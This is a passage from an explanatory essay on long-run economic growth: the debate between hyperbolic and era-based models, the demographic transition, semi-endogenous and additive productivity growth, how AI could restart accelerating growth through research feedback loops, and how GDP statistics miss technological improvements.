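Christiano agreed that the early record provides very little evidence, but he didn't think this helped the case for separate eras. Without good data, a forecaster has to rely more on how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with, and Christiano considered continuous acceleration with random shocks the simpler hypothesis.

A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any history more closely, so part of its success comes from flexibility alone. If each number has ten equally plausible values, a hyperbola with three numbers has a thousand versions, while Hanson's models, with eight, have a hundred million. If both kinds of model start out equally likely, each version of Hanson's starts with a far smaller probability and has to fit far better to make up for it. Hanson's models do fit much better, with an average error of under 2% instead of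 10%, but that comparison uses a hyperbola without shocks. Roodman's model allows for shocks, and Christiano expected it to beat a series of exponentials in a comparison on equal terms, but neither he nor Garfinkel ran one.

Another commenter found the argument from simplicity only mildly convincing, because knowledge of how similar systems behave could easily outweigh it. Garfinkel's preference for a one-off transition comes largely from such knowledge. In his reading, most prominent economic historians believe that growth began to work differently around the industrial revolution. Premodern economies depended on plants for nearly all their energy, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much energy each person could use until fossil fuels removed that limit. The industrial revolution also happened mainly in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made hardly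 any technological progress in the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that larger populations innovate faster.

Historians have suggested causes for such a transition. Garfinkel cites Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages at a time when coal was unusually cheap. This gave employers a strong reason to replace workers with coal-powered machines, which would have been unprofitable where labour was cheap and fuel expensive.

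Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial societies, including education, finance, transport and organised research. The number of differences did not persuade Christiano. If they changed independently, their combined effect would be gradual, so a sudden transition requires them to change together, and Christiano wanted a reason why they would. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries and that several probably caused others, although he admitted that the causal accounts never quite satisfied him.

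Christiano treats the difference between Britain and China as random variation that a model of this sort should allow. A lead of a few centuries is small on a scale of ten thousand years, and he thinks China might well have industrialised within another 500 years or so if Britain had not. This defends the continuous model only by making it too imprecise to date an industrial revolution to within a few centuries.

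They also disagreed about the period after 1500, where the data are better. Christiano considers the rise in growth over those centuries clear evidence of continuous acceleration and a terrible fit for three exponentials. Garfinkel replied that a transition could easily take a few hundred years to spread around the world. He also considers the figures before 1800 little better than guesses. Population surged partly because of a one-time event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which could grow on land unsuited to wheat or rice.

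The growth rates implied by Hanson's preferred fit narrow this disagreement. Christiano is right that a simple sum of farming and industry changes too quickly, which is why Hanson needed either a fourth term or an exponent of 0.094. But if an era can take four centuries to become established, both hypotheses predict steadily rising growth since 1500, so that pattern can't be used to decide between them.

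How much weight the older data deserve depends on whether the chance of acceleration depends on years elapsed or on doublings of output. If acceleration is equally likely in every century, the 11,500 years from 10,000 BC to 1500 should count far more than the 500 years since. Christiano thinks acceleration tends to come after a certain amount of growth. Output doubled about seven times before 1500 and about eight times since, so by his measure the two periods matter about equally. His assumption makes Garfinkel's audit less damaging, because the audit concerns less than half of the relevant history. It also makes the recent slowdown more damaging, because several doublings have now passed without acceleration.

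Roodman agreed with most of what Christiano wrote. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that he should have focused on whether *B* is above zero rather than whether it equals one. He had used *B* = 1 for the archaeological graphs because the difference between zero and one is large enough to see, and he conceded that switching between the two tests might have misled readers. So his archaeological evidence counts mainly against Kremer's strict proportionality and much less against Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

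Roodman also asked for explicit assumptions about error. Anyone can draw a curve through the record and attribute every departure from it to chance, so a claim that one model fits better means little without assumptions about how large and how independent the departures should be. Roodman's paper states these assumptions, while Hanson's and Garfinkel's do not. Under those assumptions, his own model could not explain the industrial surge as ordinary chance. He wrote that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that all of them may be behind us, but he had not found a simple set of equations in which the present state of an economy produces such episodes.

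### A date on a curve or a jump without a schedule

The two views have more similar implications than the dispute suggests. In Hanson's figures, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. The growth rate therefore rose almost in proportion to output, but in steps that approximate a hyperbola with *B* of about 0.9.

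Roodman noted that the steps would also end in a singularity if they continued. An era in which output doubled every two weeks for eight doublings would last four months. The next era, 170 times as fast, would double output every two hours and end in less than a day. Hanson didn't extend the sequence that far and expected physical limits to stop it. He calculated that even a slow next era, with output doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would last only 40 years.

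The two views differ in how much a forecaster can say about timing. On a continuous curve, today's growth rate and an estimate of *B* determine a date, however uncertain. With separate eras, growth can stay at 3% for a long time and then jump, and the current growth rate doesn't indicate when. Hanson gets dates only by assuming that eras last for similar numbers of doublings. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls his projection a reasonable best guess if the eras follow a regular pattern, but says there is no strong reason why they should.

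A forecaster could estimate how often jumps occur without trying to date the next one. Hanson's record contains two jumps between human economies in about 26 doublings of output. If jumps are equally likely in every doubling, and output keeps doubling every 20 years, the chance of at least one in the next century is about one in three. If they are instead equally likely in every year, the chance is about one in ten thousand, because the record spans two million years. Two events are too few to show whether doublings or years are the right unit. Counting by doublings seems better motivated, since a larger economy tries out more ideas, but the continuous model relies on the same mechanism.

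Because growth has jumped twice before, Garfinkel thinks it is more likely than not to jump at least once more, at some unspecified time. But he sees less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic curve suggests. When a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he suspects that most such rises are one-off changes. Christiano sums up the long-run evidence on rapid acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". He considers even that important, because many people assume that the future will resemble the recent past.

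The two views also imply different signs to watch for. If growth follows one curve, the acceleration should be visible in total output as it happens. If a new era is coming, the first sign would be a small part of the economy growing much faster than the rest. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

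## Why growth stopped accelerating, and whether AI could restart it

World output and world population both grew fastest in the 1960s. The table combines Roodman's output series with United Nations estimates of population.

| Decade | Output growth per year | Population growth per year | Growth of output per person | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 15 years |
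| 1960s | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 14 years |
| 1970s | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 19 years |
| 1980s | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 23 years |
| 1990s | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 23 years |
| 2000s | 3.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 19 years |
| 2010 to 2019 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 20 years |

Output grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019. On Roodman's fitted curve, an increase of that size should have more than doubled the growth rate, but the rate fell by over a quarter.

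Output per person recovered after 2000, largely through catch-up growth, as China, India and other poorer countries adopted technology that already existed. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the same grantmaker as Roodman's essay, states that income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson sees no sign of acceleration there, and perhaps some recent slowing.

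### The demographic transition

In the loop Kremer described, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. The last step stopped working when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition.

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this explanation in the Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He plotted the doubling time of world output against the date and found that it shortened steadily until about 1960, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but then stopped shortening. The explanation is that machines had let each worker produce more but couldn't invent anything themselves, so extra output no longer brought extra inventors.

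Davidson dates the transition to about 1880 because he is describing the leading economies, where birth rates fell first. In most other countries, death rates fell well before birth rates, so world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. Alexander says population left von Foerster's curve in 1961, which is a little early, since population growth stayed above the curve's until about 1974.

The loop would have weakened even if birth rates had stayed high. People can have only so many children, however much food there is. If output grew 5% a year, the population would have to double every 14 years to keep incomes at subsistence. Alexander credits Paul Christiano with the idea that technology in England began to outpace the fastest possible population growth around 1650. On this view, the industrial revolution marked the point when population could no longer keep up and the gains went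 into higher incomes, more than it marked a burst of invention.

The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why growth fell. Fewer births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of researchers until the mid-1990s, but output growth had already dropped by the 1980s. Some of the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s was probably temporary, because Western Europe was still recovering from the war and closing its productivity gap with the United States. This process lasted until about 1980, according to the figures in *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022).

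### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

The loss of the loop leaves a puzzle, since growth in the leading economies did not die away but stayed near 2% a year. In 1995 Charles Jones, whose simulation of the industrial revolution came a few years later, proposed a model of research that can explain this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write its central equation as

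yearly improvement in technology = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is now the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) says how strongly extra researchers speed up progress, and β (beta) says how quickly further percentage improvements get harder. They correspond to ψ and 1 − φ in the equation Kremer used. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of technology = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

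Let the number of researchers grow by *n* percent a year and technology by *g* percent. The first factor on the right then rises by about λ*n* percent a year, and the second falls by about β*g* percent. The growth rate stays constant only if the two cancel, so that λ*n* = β*g*, or

*g* = λ*n* / β

Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows, which the model takes as given.

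The same equation can describe both the acceleration and its end. Suppose λ is 1, β is 2, and α, the exponent on labour in Kremer's model, is 2/3. In a Malthusian economy, 1% better technology supports 3% more people. Research then speeds up by 3% but gets 2% harder, so the growth rate rises by about 1%. After the demographic transition, better technology brings no extra people, so each 1% improvement lowers the growth rate by 2% unless the research workforce grows for some other reason.

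The research workforce grew in the twentieth century because a rising fraction of people went into research. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, while the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant. In the example, a research workforce growing 4% a year produces technology growth of 2% a year.

That fraction cannot rise forever, and once it stops, the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population. The UN's projection implies population growth of roughly 0.4% a year until the 2080s. If the workforce grew at that rate, technology growth in the example would eventually settle at 0.2% a year, a doubling time of about 350 years. If the workforce stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 2% to 1% in 25 years and to 0.4% in a century. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible. On this theory, a forecaster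 who assumes that recent growth will continue is also assuming that the research workforce will keep expanding.

The evidence that β is above zero comes mostly from a study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises the study's wider result as rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. For computer chips, the study's figures imply a β of only about 0.2 if λ is 1. Even with a β that small, the number of researchers had to grow by about 7% a year to keep chip density doubling every two years.

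Alexey Guzey and his co-authors objected that this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress means the number of transistors added to a chip each year, a million-fold rise in density with 18 times as many researchers makes each researcher about 56,000 times as productive. Both calculations are correct, but percentages matter for forecasting doubling times because a doubling is a percentage change.

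### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Guzey's objection leads to a different explanation of the slowdown. If technology normally improves by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage, growth rates should fall as it advances.

Philippon tested this with total factor productivity (TFP), the usual economic measure of technology. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45% growth at first, but after about 40 years TFP had doubled, so the same yearly increase was only about 1.2% growth.

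Philippon compared two simple forecasts of productivity, one with constant percentage growth and one with constant yearly additions. He fitted both to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the first period about equally well, but in the second the forecast with constant additions came close, while the one with constant percentage growth was far too high. He concludes that productivity growth has slowed only relative to an expectation of exponential growth.

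Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon ran a more formal version of the test in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They let the yearly addition and the percentage rate drift over time, made ten-year forecasts from each point in the record, and gave more weight to whichever model had forecast better. They began in 1890 with a 90% weight on exponential growth. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 almost all the weight had moved to constant additions. For the United States, the typical ten-year forecast error was 0.26 with constant additions and 0.40 with exponential growth, on a scale where TFP rises from 1 in 1890 to about 8 today.

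Constant additions also gave smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries with long records. (The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its table.) Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose almost linearly even during their fastest catch-up. China's record is ambiguous because its productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then rose rapidly.

Doubling times shrink in hyperbolic growth, but they lengthen when TFP grows by constant amounts. If TFP takes 40 years to go from 1 to 2, it takes 80 years to go from 2 to 4. Output per person grows somewhat faster than TFP because more productive workers also accumulate more machines. Philippon calculates that, with a constant population, American output would grow by 59% between 2020 and 2060 if TFP rises by constant amounts, and would double if TFP grows exponentially at its recent rate. The range for his exponential forecast, 60%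 to 160% growth, is about three times as wide as the range for his linear one, because small errors in the percentage rate compound.

In the United States, the yearly addition to productivity more than tripled around 1933, which Philippon attributes to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Using British income per person as a stand-in for productivity, he finds earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. He suggests a model in which productivity grows by a constant amount each year within an era, and each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting a new one. That implies a 39% to 63% chance that at least one new era will begin in the next century.

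Like Hanson's model, this one has eras and rare jumps, but growth slows within each era. Growth can therefore accelerate over centuries while slowing over any few decades. Three breaks are too few to support a precise probability, and the first two are based on income figures, with no data on working hours.

These results are strong evidence against extending a constant percentage rate. They are weaker evidence against the semi-endogenous model, which also predicts slower growth when the research workforce grows more slowly. Jones and Philippon's test compares only the two simple alternatives, and Jones and colleagues accept that they could not reject a curve that bends upward less sharply than an exponential. Constant additions are also compatible with ideas getting harder to find. The research workforce grew a great deal over the period, so a constant total addition means that each researcher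 added less, which requires a β above 1 in Jones's equation.

Measurement error may also explain part of the slow growth in TFP.

### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson asks whether GWP growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. He mainly argues that AI could restore the step that the demographic transition broke. If AI systems can do people's work in both research and production, more output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again. Alexander describes this as a new way to turn money into researchers. He adds that the AI need not be much smarter than people, as long as more money buys more of it.

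AI that only helps human researchers might not be enough to make growth accelerate again. Replying to a commenter on his post, Alexander pointed out that even if one AI assistant doubled a researcher's progress, a second might not triple it. The number of human researchers would still limit the pace.

The earlier equation gives a condition for acceleration. Suppose that 1% better technology lets society run θ percent more AI research, once higher output and cheaper computing have had time to take effect. Research speeds up by λθ percent and gets β percent harder, so growth accelerates if

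λ × θ > β

θ was 3 in the Malthusian example, but nobody knows what it would be for AI. With β at 2, θ would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate if AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, and 4 if duplication reduced λ to 0.5. At that value of λ, 100 times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. Limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI automates research, according to the title of a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI. The report is cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).

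Davidson's second argument does not depend on research. In ordinary growth models, extra machines add less and less to output because there are too few workers to run them. If AI could run them, output could rise in proportion to capital, and capital would grow at a rate of

(share of output invested) × (output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose the world invests a quarter of its output, owns capital worth three years of output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Capital and output then grow by 3.3% a year. Technology that doubled output per unit of capital would raise growth to 11.7%, and another doubling would raise it to 28%. In an economy that still needs human workers, the same improvements would make people richer but speed up growth only temporarily.

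His third argument holds even for someone who trusts no theory of growth. Growth has sped up a great deal in the past, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth of income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He discounts this somewhat because few of them specialised in such long forecasts, and the survey included growth data only for the twentieth century and no questions about extreme outcomes. He concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain.

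The historical part of the argument is also weaker than it may seem. The old loop overcame the growing difficulty of research when new ideas were mostly about farming, but a loop made of computers might not overcome it in chip design or medicine. We also can't use a curve fitted to the old loop to predict when AI will be able to replace researchers, because the curve describes what happens while a loop is working.

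### Tasks that AI cannot do, and resources it cannot replace

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that whether AI could make growth accelerate again depends on how well information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, producers can shift towards the input that is improving fastest, but if it is below 1, the scarce input increasingly limits what the others can produce.

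Hanson's formula for combining an old and a new economy can illustrate the difference. Let *x* be information and *y* everything else, both starting at 1, with

*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *a*). If information increases a thousandfold while the other input stays the same, output rises 96-fold with an elasticity of 1.25 but only doubles with an elasticity of 0.5. In the second case, more information cannot raise output any further. A few tasks that AI cannot do could limit growth in this way, however good AI became at all the others.

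Nordhaus simulated an economy with the higher elasticity, a constant workforce, and technology that made capital 10% more productive each year. Growth looked unremarkable for decades and became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grew explosively, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital. He then looked for signs of this process in American data up to about 2015, counting growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

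| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | About 1% a year from 2000 to 2014, far below its peak in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
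| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but over a century away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing shows up as productivity in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The two dates are less informative than the other results because he got them by extending recent trends at a constant pace. In the process he was testing for, capital's share rises faster as growth speeds up, so extending the early trend in a straight line could put the date much too late. The data also end before AI systems could do much office work or programming.

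Consumer spending gives some evidence of bottlenecks. When a good gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but usually not enough to keep its share of their spending from falling. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found this pattern overall. Spending therefore shifts towards the sectors where productivity grows slowly. This has lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

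Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits because he thinks production can use far fewer resources as technology improves. As evidence, he cites ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, which used about ten trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop. But moving a tonne of steel or growing a tonne of wheat has not become trillions of times more efficient. Roodman's simulated economy also collapsed when it used up resources faster than they could renew.

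### How strong the loop is now

The best place to look for a new loop is AI research itself, where AI systems already write code and help to design their successors. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort.
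2. The percentage increase in research effort from AI that is 1% more capable.
3. The percentage increase in AI capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, but if it is below 1, successive improvements shrink and eventually fade.

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's model. Since *g* = λ*n*/β during steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been roughly tripling every year, so they set the ratio to 1. For the third quantity they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI systems. The loop then sustains itself only if the second quantity is at least 1/6.5, which means a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research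 at least about 15% more productive.

They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. The product of all three quantities is then about 0.6, so AI is speeding up its own development, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration. They think this feedback loop is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

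The threshold is very sensitive to the first quantity. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and AI has already passed it. If instead effort grows tenfold and efficiency triples, the threshold is about 32%. Effort may well be growing faster than they assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

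The 9% is uncertain too, because it relies on people's reports of their own productivity. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported about a fourfold gain with one of its Claude models. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't mean proportionately more progress.

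A loop above the threshold might also fall back below it. If AI improves only some of the algorithms a system needs, the others limit the total gain, just as a scarce input does in Nordhaus's theory. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI starts to improve the other algorithms too. Shortages of computing power for experiments or of training data could have the same effect, a possibility that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also raises.

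Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not show up in gross world product. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, but get better at nursing or construction much more slowly. So far, AI's effect on the wider economy has been small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said that AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

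The full loop that Davidson describes, in which higher output pays for more AI, is therefore still hard to detect. AI companies buy far more computing power than before, but largely with money from investors who expect higher output later.

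## What modern output figures miss about technology

Even if AI and output were already reinforcing each other, the effect would be hard to see in gross world product. Most of its growth comes from additional workers and machines, and much of it from poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already use. Official statistics also miss some of the improvements that new technology brings.

### Splitting growth into its sources

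Economists separate technology from the other sources of growth with an equation:

output growth = (labour's share × growth of labour) + (capital's share × growth of capital) + TFP growth

Growth accounting multiplies each input's growth by its share of income, and the output growth left over is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If capital earns 40% of income and grows by 5%, while labour earns 60% and grows by 1%, capital contributes 2 percentage points and labour 0.6. If output grew by 3.2%, the remaining 0.6 points are TFP growth. The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database™ Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) applies this method to the whole world.

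| Percentage points per year | 2000 to 2007 | 2011 to 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hours of work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| More skilled workers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| More computers and other IT capital | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| More capital of other kinds | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Growth of world output (parts may not sum because of rounding) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

World population grew by 1.1% a year in the 2010s, but extra hours of work added only about half a percentage point to annual output growth, mainly because 1% more work without more machines raises output by less than 1%. Capital accounted for about three quarters of output growth between 2011 and 2019.

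At the 2011 to 2019 rate, output doubles every 21 years. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.1% a year implies a doubling time of about 700 years, though the growth rate is rounded, so the true figure could be between 460 and 1,400 years. At the 2024 rate, TFP would double in about a century. A forecaster who treats the doubling time of output as the doubling time of technology is therefore making a very large assumption.

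TFP is also an imperfect measure of technology. Because it is a remainder, it includes errors and the effects of idle capacity. World TFP fell by 1.9% in 2020 and rose by 2.0% in 2021, even though businesses did not lose know-how and then regain it. TFP also depends on what the statistician subtracts. The Conference Board subtracts gains in workers' skills, which a calculation based only on hours would leave in TFP.

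TFP can also understate technology's contribution to output, because new inventions lead firms to buy machines, and growth accounting attributes the output from those machines to capital. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5%. Even with that correction, TFP growth in the 2010s would explain little of the growth in output.

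### Frontier growth and catch-up growth

Much of the investment took place in countries that were catching up. China's output grew by 7.1% a year from 2011 to 2019, and capital contributed 6.2 points of that and TFP 0.9. A new power station in a poor province raises GWP even if engineers elsewhere have been building the same design for decades.

In 2024, world output grew by 3.2%, with growth of 4.2% in emerging and developing economies and 1.8% in mature ones. These rates imply that the emerging economies had a weight of about 58% in the world total and supplied about 2.4 percentage points, or three quarters, of world growth. The World Economic Forum's *New Report Charts Key Strategies and Trade-Offs for Long-Term Growth* (2026) similarly projects that middle-income economies will provide nearly two thirds of world growth through 2030.

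Some of the growth in poorer countries comes from rising populations and new inventions rather than catch-up. Output per hour gives a narrower estimate of catch-up because it excludes population growth. In 2024 it grew by 3.5% in emerging economies, 1.2% in mature ones and 2.5% worldwide. If the emerging economies had only matched the mature ones, the world figure would have been about 1.2%. By this rough measure, catch-up accounts for about half of the world's productivity growth.

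Catch-up growth could continue for a long time. Incomes in developing economies are about 12% of those in advanced economies, according to World Bank figures in Ahotor Online's *Global growth to ease to 2.6% in 2026 as challenges persist*. If they grew two percentage points a year faster than incomes in advanced economies, closing the gap would take more than a century. World output could therefore keep doubling every few decades while the technological frontier hardly moved. Growth could also slow once poor countries had caught up, even if inventors were as productive as ever.

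### How price indexes lose improvements in quality

To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If a camera costs the same as last year but takes much better pictures, they should record a fall in the price of photography. If they don't, real output leaves out the improvement.

Light is a good test because an hour of a given brightness is much the same service whether it comes from an oil lamp or an electric bulb. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the efficiency of lighting devices since Babylonian times and used this to calculate the price of light itself. By comparison, a traditional price index starting around 1800 overstated price growth, and so understated output growth, by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points a year over roughly 190 years.

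The error arises when people switch to a new product. Suppose a household replaces candles with gas lamps that give the same light for a tenth of the money. A traditional index follows the price of candles before the switch and the price of gas after it. If neither price changes, the index doesn't change either, so it misses the 90% fall in the cost of light.

Nordhaus concluded that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output since the industrial revolution. De Long tried to correct for this kind of error across the whole economy with his fourfold adjustment for new goods. But lighting is an extreme case. Potatoes haven't improved a thousandfold, and most spending goes on things that have improved more than potatoes but less than lighting.

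The same difficulty now affects AI, where estimates of price falls differ widely. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tracked the price of the cheapest language model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by 97% a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of given quality fell by 94%. The economist Jonathan Haskel (2026) says he and his colleagues found quality-adjusted falls of about 30%.

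Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025. The volume of AI services therefore grew almost 40-fold if prices fell by 94%, but only about 3.5-fold if they fell by 30%. The two price estimates may cover different services, but the gap also reflects uncertainty about what counts as an improvement. A model that solves harder mathematics problems isn't necessarily better at drafting a routine email, and Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain.

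### Goods without a price

GDP values most goods at the price buyers pay, so a free map or a free chatbot answer adds nothing directly. GDP can even fall when drivers stop buying road atlases because their phones show them the way, although the drivers are better off. GDP also misses some of the value of paid software. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that an AI model can serve an extra user at almost no cost, and that much of the value goes to users and other firms without passing through any sale.

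Economists have tried to value free goods by offering people money to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used such offers to build a measure they call GDP-B, which adds the benefits of new and free goods to ordinary GDP. They carried out some of the offers, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Including Facebook would have raised measured annual growth in the United States by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points.

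These figures aren't directly comparable with ordinary GDP. They measure how much worse off people would be without a service, whereas GDP counts only what people pay for it. Tap water is worth far more to a household than its water bill, and GDP leaves out that difference too. Adding the full benefit of free goods to GDP, which counts paid goods only at their price, would exaggerate the importance of free goods.

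Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI production from the electricity and chips that data centres use, so they don't need to survey users. Their measure includes free chatbot answers, because those use computing power, but it also counts answers that nobody found useful.

### Why a cheaper technology may barely change output

Even perfect measurement would not make every improvement visible in total output, as Howes's example of medieval manufacturing showed. To a first approximation,

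percentage rise in output = share of spending × percentage rise in productivity

with both percentages measured in logarithms. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. If a sector with 2% of spending halves its costs, its productivity doubles, and output rises by

0.02 × ln 2 = 0.014

or about 1.4%. This happens once. If the improvement takes ten years, it adds 0.14 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and then nothing. An economy growing by 3.5% a year would temporarily double in a little over 19 years instead of 20.

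Nordhaus found that goods that become cheaper usually take a smaller share of American consumer spending, so further improvements often add less to output. Suppose that each halving of costs also cuts the sector's share by a quarter. The first halving adds 1.4% to output, the next 1.0% and the one after that 0.8%. The total is below 6% no matter how many halvings follow. If the share had stayed at its initial 2%, ten halvings would have added 15%.

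Semiconductors are a milder case. Korinek and McKelvey note that semiconductors' share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable through decades of enormous improvement, because each generation of chips was much cheaper for the same performance. The share didn't collapse, because people found new uses for computing.

The approximation works best for small changes. It can greatly understate the damage from losing an essential input such as electricity, which accounts for a small share of spending but supports almost everything else. It also leaves out later inventions that a cheaper technology makes possible. A cheaper microscope might add almost nothing to output this year but help biologists find a vaccine twenty years later.

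### Delays between invention and output

Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, but this often required a new building. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. The large rise in productivity that Philippon attributes partly to electricity came around 1933.

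Computers followed a similar course. American firms invested heavily in them from the 1970s, but efficiency did not improve at first (Fortune, 2026). The gains appeared in the mid-1990s. According to the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026), labour productivity in US business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, then by 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. Computers may have permanently raised the level of productivity, but the faster growth lasted less than a decade.

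Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of such delays through the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a workshop's 100 workers make 100 chairs a day, and the owner moves ten of them to redesigning the workshop. Output falls to 90 chairs while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers are producing a better workshop, but statisticians don't count that as output. If 100 workers can make 120 chairs a day after the redesign, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although the true gain is 20%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

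The J-curve makes low productivity figures hard to interpret, because we would expect them during heavy investment whether or not the technology eventually makes us more productive.

### What AI has added so far

AI can raise output when firms build data centres and when people use AI to produce more. Only the increase from use is evidence that the technology makes work more productive. A data centre counts towards GDP in the year it is built, even if the models it runs turn out to be useless.

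*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates the construction effect by adding up US investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computer equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of annualised growth, or about a third. Some of the categories include spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

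Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Computer equipment makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to analysts cited by ColoradoBiz, and much of it comes from Asia. If all the equipment in a $1 billion data centre is foreign, the project adds only about $250 million to US GDP. The Richmond Fed puts AI investment's share of US growth in the first half of 2025 at nearly 92%, but that figure probably includes imported equipment. US growth slowed to 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026 as AI-related imports surged, according to Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter* (2026).

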